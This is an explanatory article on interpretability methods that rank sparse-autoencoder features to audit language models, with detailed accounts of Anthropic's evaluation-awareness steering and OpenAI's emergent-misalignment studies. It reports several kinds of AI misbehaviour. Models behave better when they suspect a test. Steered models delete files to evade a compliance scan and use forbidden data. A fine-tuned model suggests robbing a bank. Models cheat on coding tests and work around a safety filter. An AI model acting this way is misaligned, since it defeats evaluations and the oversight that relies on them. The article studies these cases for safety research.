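# What a few top-ranked features can show about a whole language model

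## How features are extracted, ranked and turned into claims

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. One common method compares a language model before and after some stage of training. Researchers break the model's internal numbers down into a very large set of components, called features, and measure how strongly each feature responds before and after. They then rank the features by how much their responses changed and examine the few at the top. They use those few to draw conclusions about what the training did, and sometimes about the model as a whole.

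### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's AI assistants, one such list accompanies each token from the first layer to the last. Each layer uses this list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the list the residual stream and writes it, at any depth, as the sum of the token's starting vector and every update so far.

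A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number. Most attempts to interpret a layer one neuron at a time run into trouble because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One might call a neuron the neuron for blue if its output is large whenever the text mentions blue and near zero otherwise, but a polysemantic neuron would also respond strongly to things unrelated to blue.

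The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network has one dimension, a single number h, in which to store two features that are each present or absent, such as "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog". It stores the French feature as +1 and the dog feature as −1. A positive h means French, a negative h means a dog, and the scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero and the text looks like one with neither. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, that happens once in 10,000 cases. Packing features together therefore causes few errors as long as they are rare, but anyone who inspects the one neuron finds that it responds to both French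 and dogs.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Two features can be at right angles to each other, in a space with enough dimensions for both, and still produce two polysemantic neurons if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Whether or not superposition occurs, polysemantic neurons are a reason to look for directions in activation space rather than individual neurons.

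### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that finds such directions. Researchers train it to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a very large set. The full set is the dictionary. For an activation vector x, the result is

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F + e

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly the feature fires on this token, b is a constant vector, and e is the error, the part the features don't reconstruct. The encoder, which is the first half of the SAE, computes each strength as fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ), with learned weights wᵢ and a learned offset cᵢ. A strength is therefore never negative, and for most features on most tokens it is exactly zero.

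That sparsity comes from the training objective. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, training minimises the average of

‖e‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity. λ sets their relative weight. The second term includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because without them the SAE could reduce the activity penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, while still rebuilding exactly the same vector.

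In a toy example with invented numbers, the activation has three dimensions and the dictionary has five features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1), d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₅ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. The token's activation is x = (2.3, 1.6, 0.4). Suppose the encoder activates feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 4 at strength 2. Their sum is (1, 0, 0) + (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (2.2, 1.6, 0), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0, 0.4). Feature 3 could supply the missing 0.4, but with λ at 1, that would reduce the squared error by only 0.16 and add 0.4 to the penalty, so training favours leaving it out. Part of the error therefore comes from the same penalty that helps make the dictionary readable.

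Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all on the residual stream halfway through the model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features fired, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The rest, up to about a third, is in the error term, which no feature describes. That alone limits what any list of features can show about a whole model. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use.

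### From a numbered feature to a label, and from a label to a test

After training, features are identified only by number. To label one, researchers usually collect its top-activating examples, the texts on which it activates most strongly, and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. For one feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary, the strongest examples were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker activations also occurred on similar bridges and other landmarks. Researchers can also calculate which output tokens the feature's direction makes more likely and check whether they fit the label.

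Researchers test whether a feature has any effect by intervening on it while the model runs. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction from the activations. In the toy case, steering along feature 1 with strength 3 turns (2.3, 1.6, 0.4) into (5.3, 1.6, 0.4). Ablation removes only what the feature contributed on that token, so ablating feature 4 subtracts (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (1.1, 0, 0.4). Ablation does nothing on a token where the feature was inactive, so it measures a contribution the feature actually made, whereas steering can push the model into states it would not have reached by itself. Running either intervention on millions of features takes a lot of compute, so a common shortcut is attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much a small intervention on each feature would change the output.

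### Ranking by activation change

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two models, usually one model before and after some training. With an SAE, the simplest version needs one dictionary, two models and one set of texts. Researchers run both models on the texts, apply the dictionary to both sets of activations, and compute for every feature i

Δᵢ = (mean of fᵢ over all tokens, after training) − (mean of fᵢ over all tokens, before training)

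Sorting the features by their activation change, Δᵢ, puts those whose activation rose most at the top of the list and those that fell most at the bottom.

The formula relies on the dictionary fitting both models, although the dictionary comes from activations of only one. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a check for this, in which the company trained the SAE on one snapshot of the model and confirmed that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on others. Averaging also loses information. A feature that fires at strength 10 on one token in a hundred has a mean of 0.10. If the mean rises to 0.30, the feature may be firing on three tokens in a hundred at the same strength, on the same tokens at three times the strength, or faintly on every token in the set. These are rather different changes in the model, but they receive the same score. Because Δᵢ is a difference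 and not a ratio, a feature that rises from 2.0 to 2.1 also ranks above one that rises fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05.

### Five claims that a ranked list is used to support

Once the top features have labels, the list can stand behind statements of very different strength. From weak to strong:

1. Change: the feature's average activation on these texts differs between the two models.
2. Meaning: the feature represents what its label says.
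3. Influence: the feature affects what the model does.
4. Share: the feature accounts for much of the behaviour in question.
5. Whole model: the model in general has some property, such as being more honest or more suspicious.

Published scales mainly cover the middle of this ladder. Templeton and colleagues set out to establish two things about a feature: specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature fires, and influence on behaviour. Specificity belongs to the ladder's meaning level. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. The lowest is that a feature's value is statistically present in the activations. Higher levels include recovering the feature's actual direction and intervening to change behaviour by the claimed pathway, and the highest is an account that predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. Their scale divides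 recovery more finely than the ladder above, but it concerns features within a single network, so it has no level for a change between two models or a verdict on a model's general character.

An invented example shows how far a claim can go beyond the ranking it is based on. A bank fine-tunes an assistant, which declined to answer 10 of 100 test questions about investments before the training and 40 afterwards. The bank's researchers rank features by activation change on those questions. The top feature's mean activation rose from 0.10 to 0.30, and a language model labeled it "legal risk". The researchers want to report that training made the assistant wary of the law.

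So far they have measured only a change on 100 questions. They could test a second batch of investment questions to learn whether the rise occurs on questions of that kind or only in the first batch, but they would not learn what the feature represents, however many batches they tested.

To check what a feature means, researchers need texts chosen without regard to the ranking, such as casual messages about the danger of a lawsuit and formal contract language about nothing risky. The feature might fire on "the tenant shall" and on a recipe written in legalese, but not on a friend's warning that someone could get sued. In that case, the rise from 0.10 to 0.30 is real, but the label is wrong because the feature tracks formal language.

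Even if the label survives, the assistant's activations might encode legal risk without its refusals depending on it. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about the deception-related features they found, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Showing that a feature influences behavior requires an intervention. When the researchers ablate the feature, refusals drop from 40 to 34, and when they ablate randomly chosen features, refusals stay at 40. That is decent evidence that the feature affects refusals, but not that its label is right, because ablating a formal-language feature could have had the same effect. The ladder therefore orders claims by how much they assert, and a claim on a higher rung does not imply the ones below it. Shi and colleagues state the same reservation about their own levels.

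Training added 30 refusals and ablation removed 6. If all 6 are among the new ones, that is a fifth of the increase, and the researchers have not found the cause of the other 24. Barez and colleagues, using refusal as an example in their survey, point out that a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusing need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. They regard changing a behaviour by intervention as a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism that produces it.

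Suppose instead that ablation removes 28 of the 30 new refusals. The researchers could fairly say that this feature accounts for most of the new refusals on investment questions. Calling the assistant "wary of the law" is a much broader claim, and nobody has tested it on tenancy disputes or tax penalties, which it may discuss as freely as it did before the training. To support a claim about the whole model, researchers need to measure its behaviour and internals across the range of situations the claim names, using material that played no part in finding the feature.

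### Ranked lists in safety reports

Ranked lists matter to more than specialists because they now appear in system cards, the reports on capabilities and risks that developers publish with new models. Researchers at OpenAI have ranked features in GPT-4o in a similar way. The Sonnet 4.5 card listed the ten features that rose most on each of six sets of texts, and Anthropic recommended there that audits of model internals become a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

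The company's next flagship report, on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, shows how heavily a ranking can be filtered before readers see it. Anthropic staff inspected the top ten rising features by hand and published examples of the more notable and interpretable ones, with their ranks. For a test built around blackmail, the published table of rising features lists only the second-ranked feature, labeled "Narrative storytelling prose". The report calls the significance of such trends unclear, then raises a much broader possibility, that the model increasingly regards the test scenarios as low-stakes stories or roleplay.

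Later reports used the same tools but ranked features differently. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed SAE features among the methods it had tried as practical aids in its alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company used gradient attribution to pick out causally important features, according to the summary page *White-Box Interpretability*. The features' labels included "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", which readers can easily mistake for findings about the model's character.

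Evidence of this kind is becoming more important because outputs are becoming less reliable as evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model's outputs expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it uses interpretability research, among other sources, to assess the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human monitor to read. He also says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards work with nearer uses, including monitoring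 and investigating incidents in which models misbehaved. Those investigations often depend on finding out what was happening inside a model when it acted, and they are partly meant to explain the causes to the public.

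## Two published analyses built on the features that rose most

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an analysis that ranked features by how much their activation changed, then tested some of them. Anthropic was studying what the later stages of training had changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it tested four features from its top-ten lists. OpenAI was studying why GPT-4o, after training on a few thousand pieces of bad advice about one topic, gave malicious answers about others. It tested a thousand features, and most of those that turned out to matter ranked well below the top ten.

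### What rose in Claude Sonnet 4.5

During Sonnet 4.5's post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, the model wrote more and more often that a test scenario looked like a test. Anthropic calls this evaluation awareness. Models rarely do anything harmful when they write that they are being tested, so a model that has become good at spotting tests may look safer in them than it is in ordinary use. Excluding the trials in which the model mentions a test works only if it mentions every test it recognises. Anthropic therefore looked inside the model to find out whether it could recognise a test without mentioning it and behave better as a result.

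The company compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model. Four of the six lists it published come from tests for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. One test set, Synthetic Honeypots, contains machine-written scenarios in which the model works alone with software tools and has a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The other three sets are about blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes.

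Anthropic singled out four features that rose on these tests. "Fake or suspicious content" fires on false statements and invented terms, and its direction makes words like "fraud" more likely. "Machine-generated text" fires on boilerplate and nonsense and promotes "lorem", the first word of the usual placeholder text. "Fictional content and entities" promotes "fictional". "Rationalism and AI safety" fires on discussions of AI safety and on text about the Rationalist movement and its websites. The table gives the ranks of these four features and of a fifth that Anthropic staff labeled by hand. A dash means the feature was outside the top ten.

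| Feature | Synthetic Honeypots | Blackmail | Research Sabotage | Financial Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual/NSFW roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The four features hold 10 of the 40 places, including 4 in the blackmail list. Roughly half of the other 30 places go to features with labels about formatting, code or word fragments. A feature for the colon after a field name in JSON, a common data format, appears in three of the four lists, and one for word fragments appears in two. "Sexual/NSFW roleplay" takes three places and ranks first in the Financial Crimes list. This is odd, and it may be one more sign that the model treats the scenario as make-believe, or the label may be wrong. Anthropic did not go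 on to test this feature.

A language model wrote most of the labels. Staff replaced the labels of the four features they discuss and of the roleplay feature, and these five account for 13 of the 40 places in the lists. So a person chose the label of every feature in the main argument, and the published lists do not give the original wording. This uneven treatment isn't necessarily a fault, since a person who reads the examples carefully may well do better than the automatic labeler.

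The honeypot list could also support a different interpretation. The features ranked 2, 5 and 8 were "AI refusal and cautious response language", "Harmful 'how to' instruction requests" and "Prompt injection attempts" (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). Those three suggest that the model has become more sensitive to harmful requests, while only two features in the list suggest that it treats the scenario as fake. Both interpretations could be true, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer one.

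The honeypot list still matters most for Anthropic's argument, because there the company measured activations on the prompts alone. On the other three tests, the averages included the model's own responses, so a feature for fakery might have risen because the model was writing that the scenario looked fake. Only two of the ten places, ranks 1 and 9 in the honeypot list, avoid this problem. But Anthropic notes that these honeypots come from a distribution very similar to prompts it used in training, so part of the rise may reflect familiarity with this kind of prompt.

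For comparison, Anthropic ran the two snapshots on random pretraining documents and on ordinary chat questions. Feature activations barely changed on the pretraining documents, so the rise in the fakery features was not part of a general drift on all text. Activations changed a lot on the chat questions, but the features that rose were mostly about chat formatting, such as the colon after "Human", which shows that a large change can be uninteresting. On a test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, features for factual explanation rose. This fits the model's behaviour, which had become less sycophantic.

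Anthropic also looked at the features that fell most, but published only notable examples, not top-ten lists. On the honeypot tests, these examples included a feature for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters and another for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that describe misaligned AIs. The company takes these declines as a sign that alignment really did improve. On a set of opinion questions, the feature that fell most represents an AI reflecting on itself. The rising features suggest that the model scored well partly because it recognised the test, while the falling ones suggest that its alignment also improved.

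As a check on the overall trend, Anthropic used a method that needs no dictionary. A language model chooses each token according to scores called logits, one for every possible token. Logit diff amplification takes the logits of an older and a newer model and exaggerates the difference:

amplified logit = new + α · (new − old)

This gives the newer model at α = 0 and the older one at α = −1. Suppose training raised one token's logit from 2 to 3 and left the other logits unchanged. At α = 1 the logit becomes 4. Each extra point multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7, so a remark that training made slightly more likely may become common enough to notice. On the honeypots, amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention a test more often, and often earlier in its answer. This supports the claim that training made such remarks more likely, but it isn't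 evidence about which features are responsible.

### What happened when Anthropic pushed against those features

To find out whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions in activation space, one at a time, at every token. Only four of the 14 came from the ranked lists. Staff found six more SAE features by other methods, such as checking which features were active when the model wrote that it was being tested. The other four were contrastive vectors. A contrastive vector is the difference between the model's activations on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the scenario is fictional or real. Staff set the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that did not garble the output, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

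On more than 80 of 100 honeypot prompts, Sonnet 4.5 without steering said it suspected a test, and it took no misaligned action on any of the 100. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made such statements significantly rarer. In some cases it also raised misaligned actions, to 8 or 9 per 100 at most, though most directions produced 5 or fewer. The older Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11 of 100 without steering.

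A hard enough push in any direction might make a model misbehave, so Anthropic repeated the test with ten SAE features picked at random. These reduced talk of testing by less, and misaligned actions stayed at zero. This is the most valuable control in the analysis because it makes that explanation unlikely. However, ten is a small sample from a dictionary whose feature numbers run past a million. Anthropic also matched the random features in length to the other SAE features but did not give the contrastive vectors a common length, so a random push as strong as the strongest contrastive one might have done more.

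In one scenario, the model works for a company that has been leaking proprietary techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that a maintenance window would let it delete the files unrecorded. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses outright. When Anthropic inhibited a vector contrasting "testing" with "conversation", the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, so Anthropic treats the case as suggestive evidence that the model refused partly because it silently recognized one. Anthropic also offers a simpler explanation, that inhibiting the vector may have somewhat damaged the model's reasoning.

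The effect depended a lot on the test. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, inhibition raised the number of misaligned actions from none to one or a few. By comparison, Sonnet 4 misbehaved on over 40% of the prompts. On the financial-crimes test, misaligned actions stayed at zero throughout, even though "fake or suspicious content" had ranked third among the rising features on that test. A feature can therefore rank high on a set of texts without visibly influencing what the model does there. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to inhibition, and with some directions inhibited, it misbehaved on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 did.

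Anthropic then tried steering at a lower strength in longer automated audits, in which another model sets up a situation and tries to draw out bad behaviour over many turns. The audits covered 50 scenarios. Inhibiting "Fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects in the experiment were well outside the range that random features produced. In one audit, the normal model refused to train a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use". With the feature inhibited, the model used the data and wrote that this broke the policy. In most of the added misconduct, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios. It showed little sign of pursuing bad goals of its own.

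The random controls don't exclude one alternative explanation, that a direction might represent both evaluation awareness and good conduct. Inhibiting it would then weaken the good conduct directly. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because neither the contrastive prompts nor the features' top examples refer to ethics, but says it can't rule it out.

Anthropic also tested whether the features predict the model's behavior without steering. It returned to the earlier snapshot for this test because the final model mentioned testing so often that too few trials remained without such a mention. It sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts and checked whether the activations of the four features predicted how the model would act. In trials where the model didn't mention a test, the activations distinguished good conduct from misconduct only slightly better than chance, and activations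 on the prompts alone were even less predictive. Anthropic concluded that the features explain a small but nonzero share of the variation between trials.

Anthropic's claims stay fairly close to this evidence. It argues that the rise of "Fake or suspicious content" is probably partly responsible for the fall in misconduct on such tests during training, which is a fair inference if it keeps the word "partly". It also concludes that the model's internal recognition of tests became more salient and influences some of its behaviour, through a mechanism nobody yet understands. This need not involve deception, since noticing a test may simply remind the model of its principles. Even in its worst steering results, the final model did no worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, so Anthropic attributes only part of the improvement over those models to evaluation awareness.

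Anthropic reports that its analysis of changing features found nothing related to deception or secrecy. This negative result is the weakest step, and Anthropic rightly cautions that the experiments are "far from airtight". A feature can matter and still rank too low for anyone to look at it, as OpenAI's results show.

### OpenAI's route from 2.1 million features to ten

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had the advantage of knowing what had gone wrong. They were studying emergent misalignment, an effect Betley and colleagues had discovered, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. For instance, after fine-tuning on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

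The OpenAI team created datasets of obviously wrong advice in eight fields, from health to mathematics, and added a dataset of insecure code. Each dataset had about 6,000 examples, and training GPT-4o on any one of them produced a misaligned model. To measure misalignment, the team gave each model 44 prompts, including a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers for malicious intent and for encouraging illegal or unethical acts.

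Their SAE had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active on any one token. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They ranked all the features by how much their average activation rose on the 44 prompts after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of the activations in that layer, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
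3. They retested those 40 at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, chose for each the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the 10 features that then produced the most misalignment.

The team limited incoherence because stronger steering tends to produce more gibberish as well as more malicious answers. A strength that garbles the model's language with one feature may barely affect it with another. The team set a separate limit for each feature so that it could compare them at a similar level of damage instead of at the same raw strength.

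For the ranking they averaged each feature's rise over the nine misaligned models. In an invented example, a feature that rises by 0.9 in the health-advice model and not at all in the other eight averages 0.1, so it ranks below a feature that rises by 0.2 in all nine. Averaging therefore tends to rank features the models share above features tied to one topic, which suits the question of why such different datasets produce the same result. The team's stated reason for averaging was to give each feature a consistent number, and they report that a single misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant features.

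They also repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, without using the 44 prompts. The table lists the final ten features with both ranks.

| Feature | Rank on the 44 evaluation prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm/satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
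| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | outside the top 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction/narration | 401 | 573 |
| First person narrative | 573 | outside the top 1,000 |

Of the ten features that steered misalignment most strongly, only "toxic persona" was among the ten that rose most, and it ranked tenth. Six of the others ranked below 200. Had OpenAI read only the labels of the ten that rose most, it would have found the toxic persona but missed all the sarcasm features. The ranking was useful in this study as a first filter that took little compute and cut the candidates by a factor of 2,100. OpenAI then used steering tests to choose among the features that remained.

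The ranks on the fine-tuning data matter because an auditor often has no test for a problem that nobody has noticed yet. Wang and colleagues call their main procedure "unfairly" advantaged for this reason. Without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona fell to 58th, and the three main sarcasm features also stayed in the top 100. An auditor who read all hundred labels might have spotted these features, but would still need a way to measure misalignment to learn which of the hundred cause it.

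### How good the evidence for the "toxic persona" is

Several kinds of evidence support the label, beyond the feature's strongest examples. In web text, the feature fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it fires on offensive passages and on jailbreaks. Its direction promotes words about killing and attacks, and steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues then used 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones to test whether the feature tracks a persona rather than nastiness in general. The feature's peak activation is higher on a random jailbreak that asks the model to play an unrestrained character than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time. It is higher on such a jailbreak than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time, so the feature seems to pick out the persona.

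Steering the original GPT-4o by adding the direction made it misaligned, and subtracting the direction in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. This is good evidence that the feature influences misalignment, but unlike ablation, steering does not measure how much the feature itself had contributed.

The rise in the toxic persona's activation also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones. Nine of those misaligned models had supplied the ranking that singled out the feature, so the tests on other models are more informative. When the team mixed correct and incorrect examples, the feature's activation rose noticeably once 5% of a dataset was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the 44 prompts too, but had become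 more deceptive on other measures.

The feature did not always track the misalignment score. Some models that the team fine-tuned on human-written answers scored as misaligned while the toxic persona feature stayed fairly inactive. These models were also rather incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think a different process was probably responsible. If they are right, the feature accompanies one kind of misalignment rather than every high score.

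The toxic persona feature also does not reproduce the whole pattern of behaviour in the misaligned models. Steering with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with "sarcasm/satire" did. When the team compared these patterns with those of the fine-tuned models, no feature's pattern matched any model's. They say their understanding of how the features relate to behaviour is limited.

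They also list reasons why their case was easy. The misbehaviour was already known, a grader could detect it, it appeared often, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the biggest changes inside the model. Hardly any of this holds for the full post-training of a new assistant such as Sonnet 4.5.

### The features that fell

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same dictionary but studied the 1,000 features that fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. OpenAI numbers these features from −1 downwards. This time the researchers steered the misaligned models towards each feature to test whether restoring it would bring back good behaviour.

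Restoring several of the features reduced misalignment, and the best was feature −1, which had fallen most. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas the other effective features all made the models less coherent. Feature −1 fires on explanatory and instructional web pages, and in chats it fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The chat evidence gives the label "assistant persona" some support beyond the web examples, for which GPT-5 had suggested "instructional explanatory content".

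Here the top of the list was the right place to look, which one would not expect from the rising features alone. But the rest of the ten most effective features are scattered down to −950, close enough to the cut-off that others may well lie beyond it. The labels of these scattered features include several kinds of advice, which fits the theme of a helpful assistant, but also "sad news" and "formal documentation", whose connection to that theme isn't obvious.

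OpenAI also found an asymmetry. The misaligned personas can push a model toward or away from misbehaviour, but many of the features that restored good behaviour had only a limited ability to make the original model misbehave when the researchers suppressed them. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned personas drive the bad behaviour while the assistant features protect against it. A report that showed only the features that rose would have left out the most effective repair OpenAI found.

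### A partial replication in smaller models

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were already working on the same problem when they learned of OpenAI's study. They published their work so far as *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. Both models are much smaller than OpenAI's, and anyone can download them.

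They ranked features slightly differently. They averaged each model's activations at the last token before its answer, subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after, and sorted 131,072 features by how closely each one's direction matched the difference. From the top 200, they chose ten per model by hand, using Claude's labels and misalignment ratings along with steering scores on 32 multiple-choice questions. Llama's ten included features for "evil" jailbreak characters and psychological manipulation, and Qwen's included features for sarcasm and fictional villains.

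The resemblance to OpenAI's list is encouraging because the models, dictionaries and ranking formula were different. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who expected misaligned personas picked the ten from 200 candidates. The training data for these dictionaries also included about 0.5% misaligned text, which may have made such features easier to find.

The fellows compared the ten features with 100 random ones. The chosen features rose more after training on bad medical advice than after training on good medical advice. In Llama, however, they also rose after the good advice, by an amount that *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* calls surprising. Part of the rise may come from fine-tuning on medical advice of any quality. If the fellows had only compared the model before and after training on bad advice, they would have counted the whole rise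 as misalignment.

When the fellows removed all ten features from one layer, the rate of misaligned answers dropped considerably in both models but did not reach zero, so some of the effect remains unexplained, as they acknowledge. The best-matching of the ten Llama features had a cosine similarity of 0.134 with the overall change, where 1 would mean the same direction. Squaring that gives about 0.018, so this feature's direction accounts for less than 2% of the squared length of the change. A feature can evidently be useful for controlling behaviour even when it is a small part of what training altered.

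### What later system cards kept and changed

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic again inhibited SAE features and contrastive vectors related to evaluation awareness. The model mentioned tests less often, as Sonnet 4.5 had, but its rates of misaligned behaviour barely changed. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that Sonnet 4.5, unlike Opus 4.5, had trained on prompts resembling honeypots, so only Sonnet 4.5 had much opportunity to learn to behave well when it saw signs of a test. The result shows that the link between these representations and behaviour can differ between two models that the same company released two months apart.

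Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 treats model diffing as a separate topic, and its steering tests use four contrastive vectors and no features from a ranked list. The random controls improved in that they were now contrastive vectors too, built from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one in which a train arrives and one in which it leaves. Steering with the vector that contrasts testing with conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The other three vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. On the blackmail, research-sabotage and financial-crimes tests, misalignment stayed near zero whichever vector Anthropic inhibited.

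Anthropic cautions that the increase in misconduct may overstate what would happen after release. The model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in real use as well as in tests, so inhibiting that thought could make it worse at spotting misuse. Anthropic also used another model, trained to describe activations in words, to look for unspoken awareness of testing in the blackmail scenarios. Steering reduced this awareness substantially, but it remained fairly common.

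In April 2026, Anthropic changed how it chose features for monitoring Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff started with a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) and distress, and used contrasting texts to find features for each. They then sampled transcripts during training and flagged those on which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, staff discarded groups where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. The ranking is used to choose transcripts for human review, and the evidence is what the model did in them.

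Feature labels need to be interpreted in context. In one flagged episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, which produced a valid solution to the task. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as the model planned this workaround. In another episode, features for policy violation and secrecy fired while the model worked around a safety filter that had blocked it. Anthropic's other evidence suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate, and the company concluded that the features tracked the act of circumventing a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

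Anthropic also steered with features related to transgressive actions. This made such an action more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because it made the transgression more prominent and the model became cautious or refused. A rise in such a feature after training would therefore be hard to interpret, even with a correct label and proof that the feature affects behaviour. Anthropic ran these analyses on early versions of the model and warns that the final version may behave differently. It had some success in tracing overly aggressive actions to training data that rewarded them, but found it difficult to attribute the changes during post-training to more general internal mechanisms.

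## What chance and selection do to a ranked list

A list sorted by size has a top entry even if its numbers are pure noise. Anthropic and OpenAI both started from dictionaries with a million or more features. Among that many, chance alone can produce changes that would look overwhelming if researchers had measured only one feature. Picking the largest change also exaggerates its size, because features often reach the top partly by chance. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect and have several remedies for it, but sparse autoencoders fit the textbook assumptions rather badly.

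### How large a change chance can produce

Suppose training changed nothing. Researchers still measure each feature's activation change on a limited set of texts, so the result misses zero by some random error. The standard error is the typical size of that miss. Dividing the change by its standard error gives a score, z, which in the simplest case follows the bell curve. A one-sided test at the 5% level counts a feature as risen if z exceeds 1.64, which happens by chance one time in twenty. For OpenAI's 2.1 million features, this gives

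2,100,000 × 0.05 = 105,000

so about 105,000 features would pass the test although none had changed.

If the errors are independent, the same multiplication gives the size of the largest change. The expected number of features above a given score is 2.1 million times the probability that a single feature exceeds it. This gives about 67 features above z = 4, about 11 above 4.4 and about one above 4.9. The largest score is therefore usually close to 5, and a typical top-ten list contains only scores above about 4.4. A z of 5 would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tries for a feature picked in advance, but noise alone normally produces a score that high at the top of this list.

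Most comparisons contain some real differences along with those due to chance. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses SAE features to find how texts from two groups of people differ. He gives an example with 10,000 features, of which 100 truly differ. A test at the 5% level that found all 100 would also pick up 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, so 83% of the 595 findings would be false.

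### Why real activations break the simple calculation

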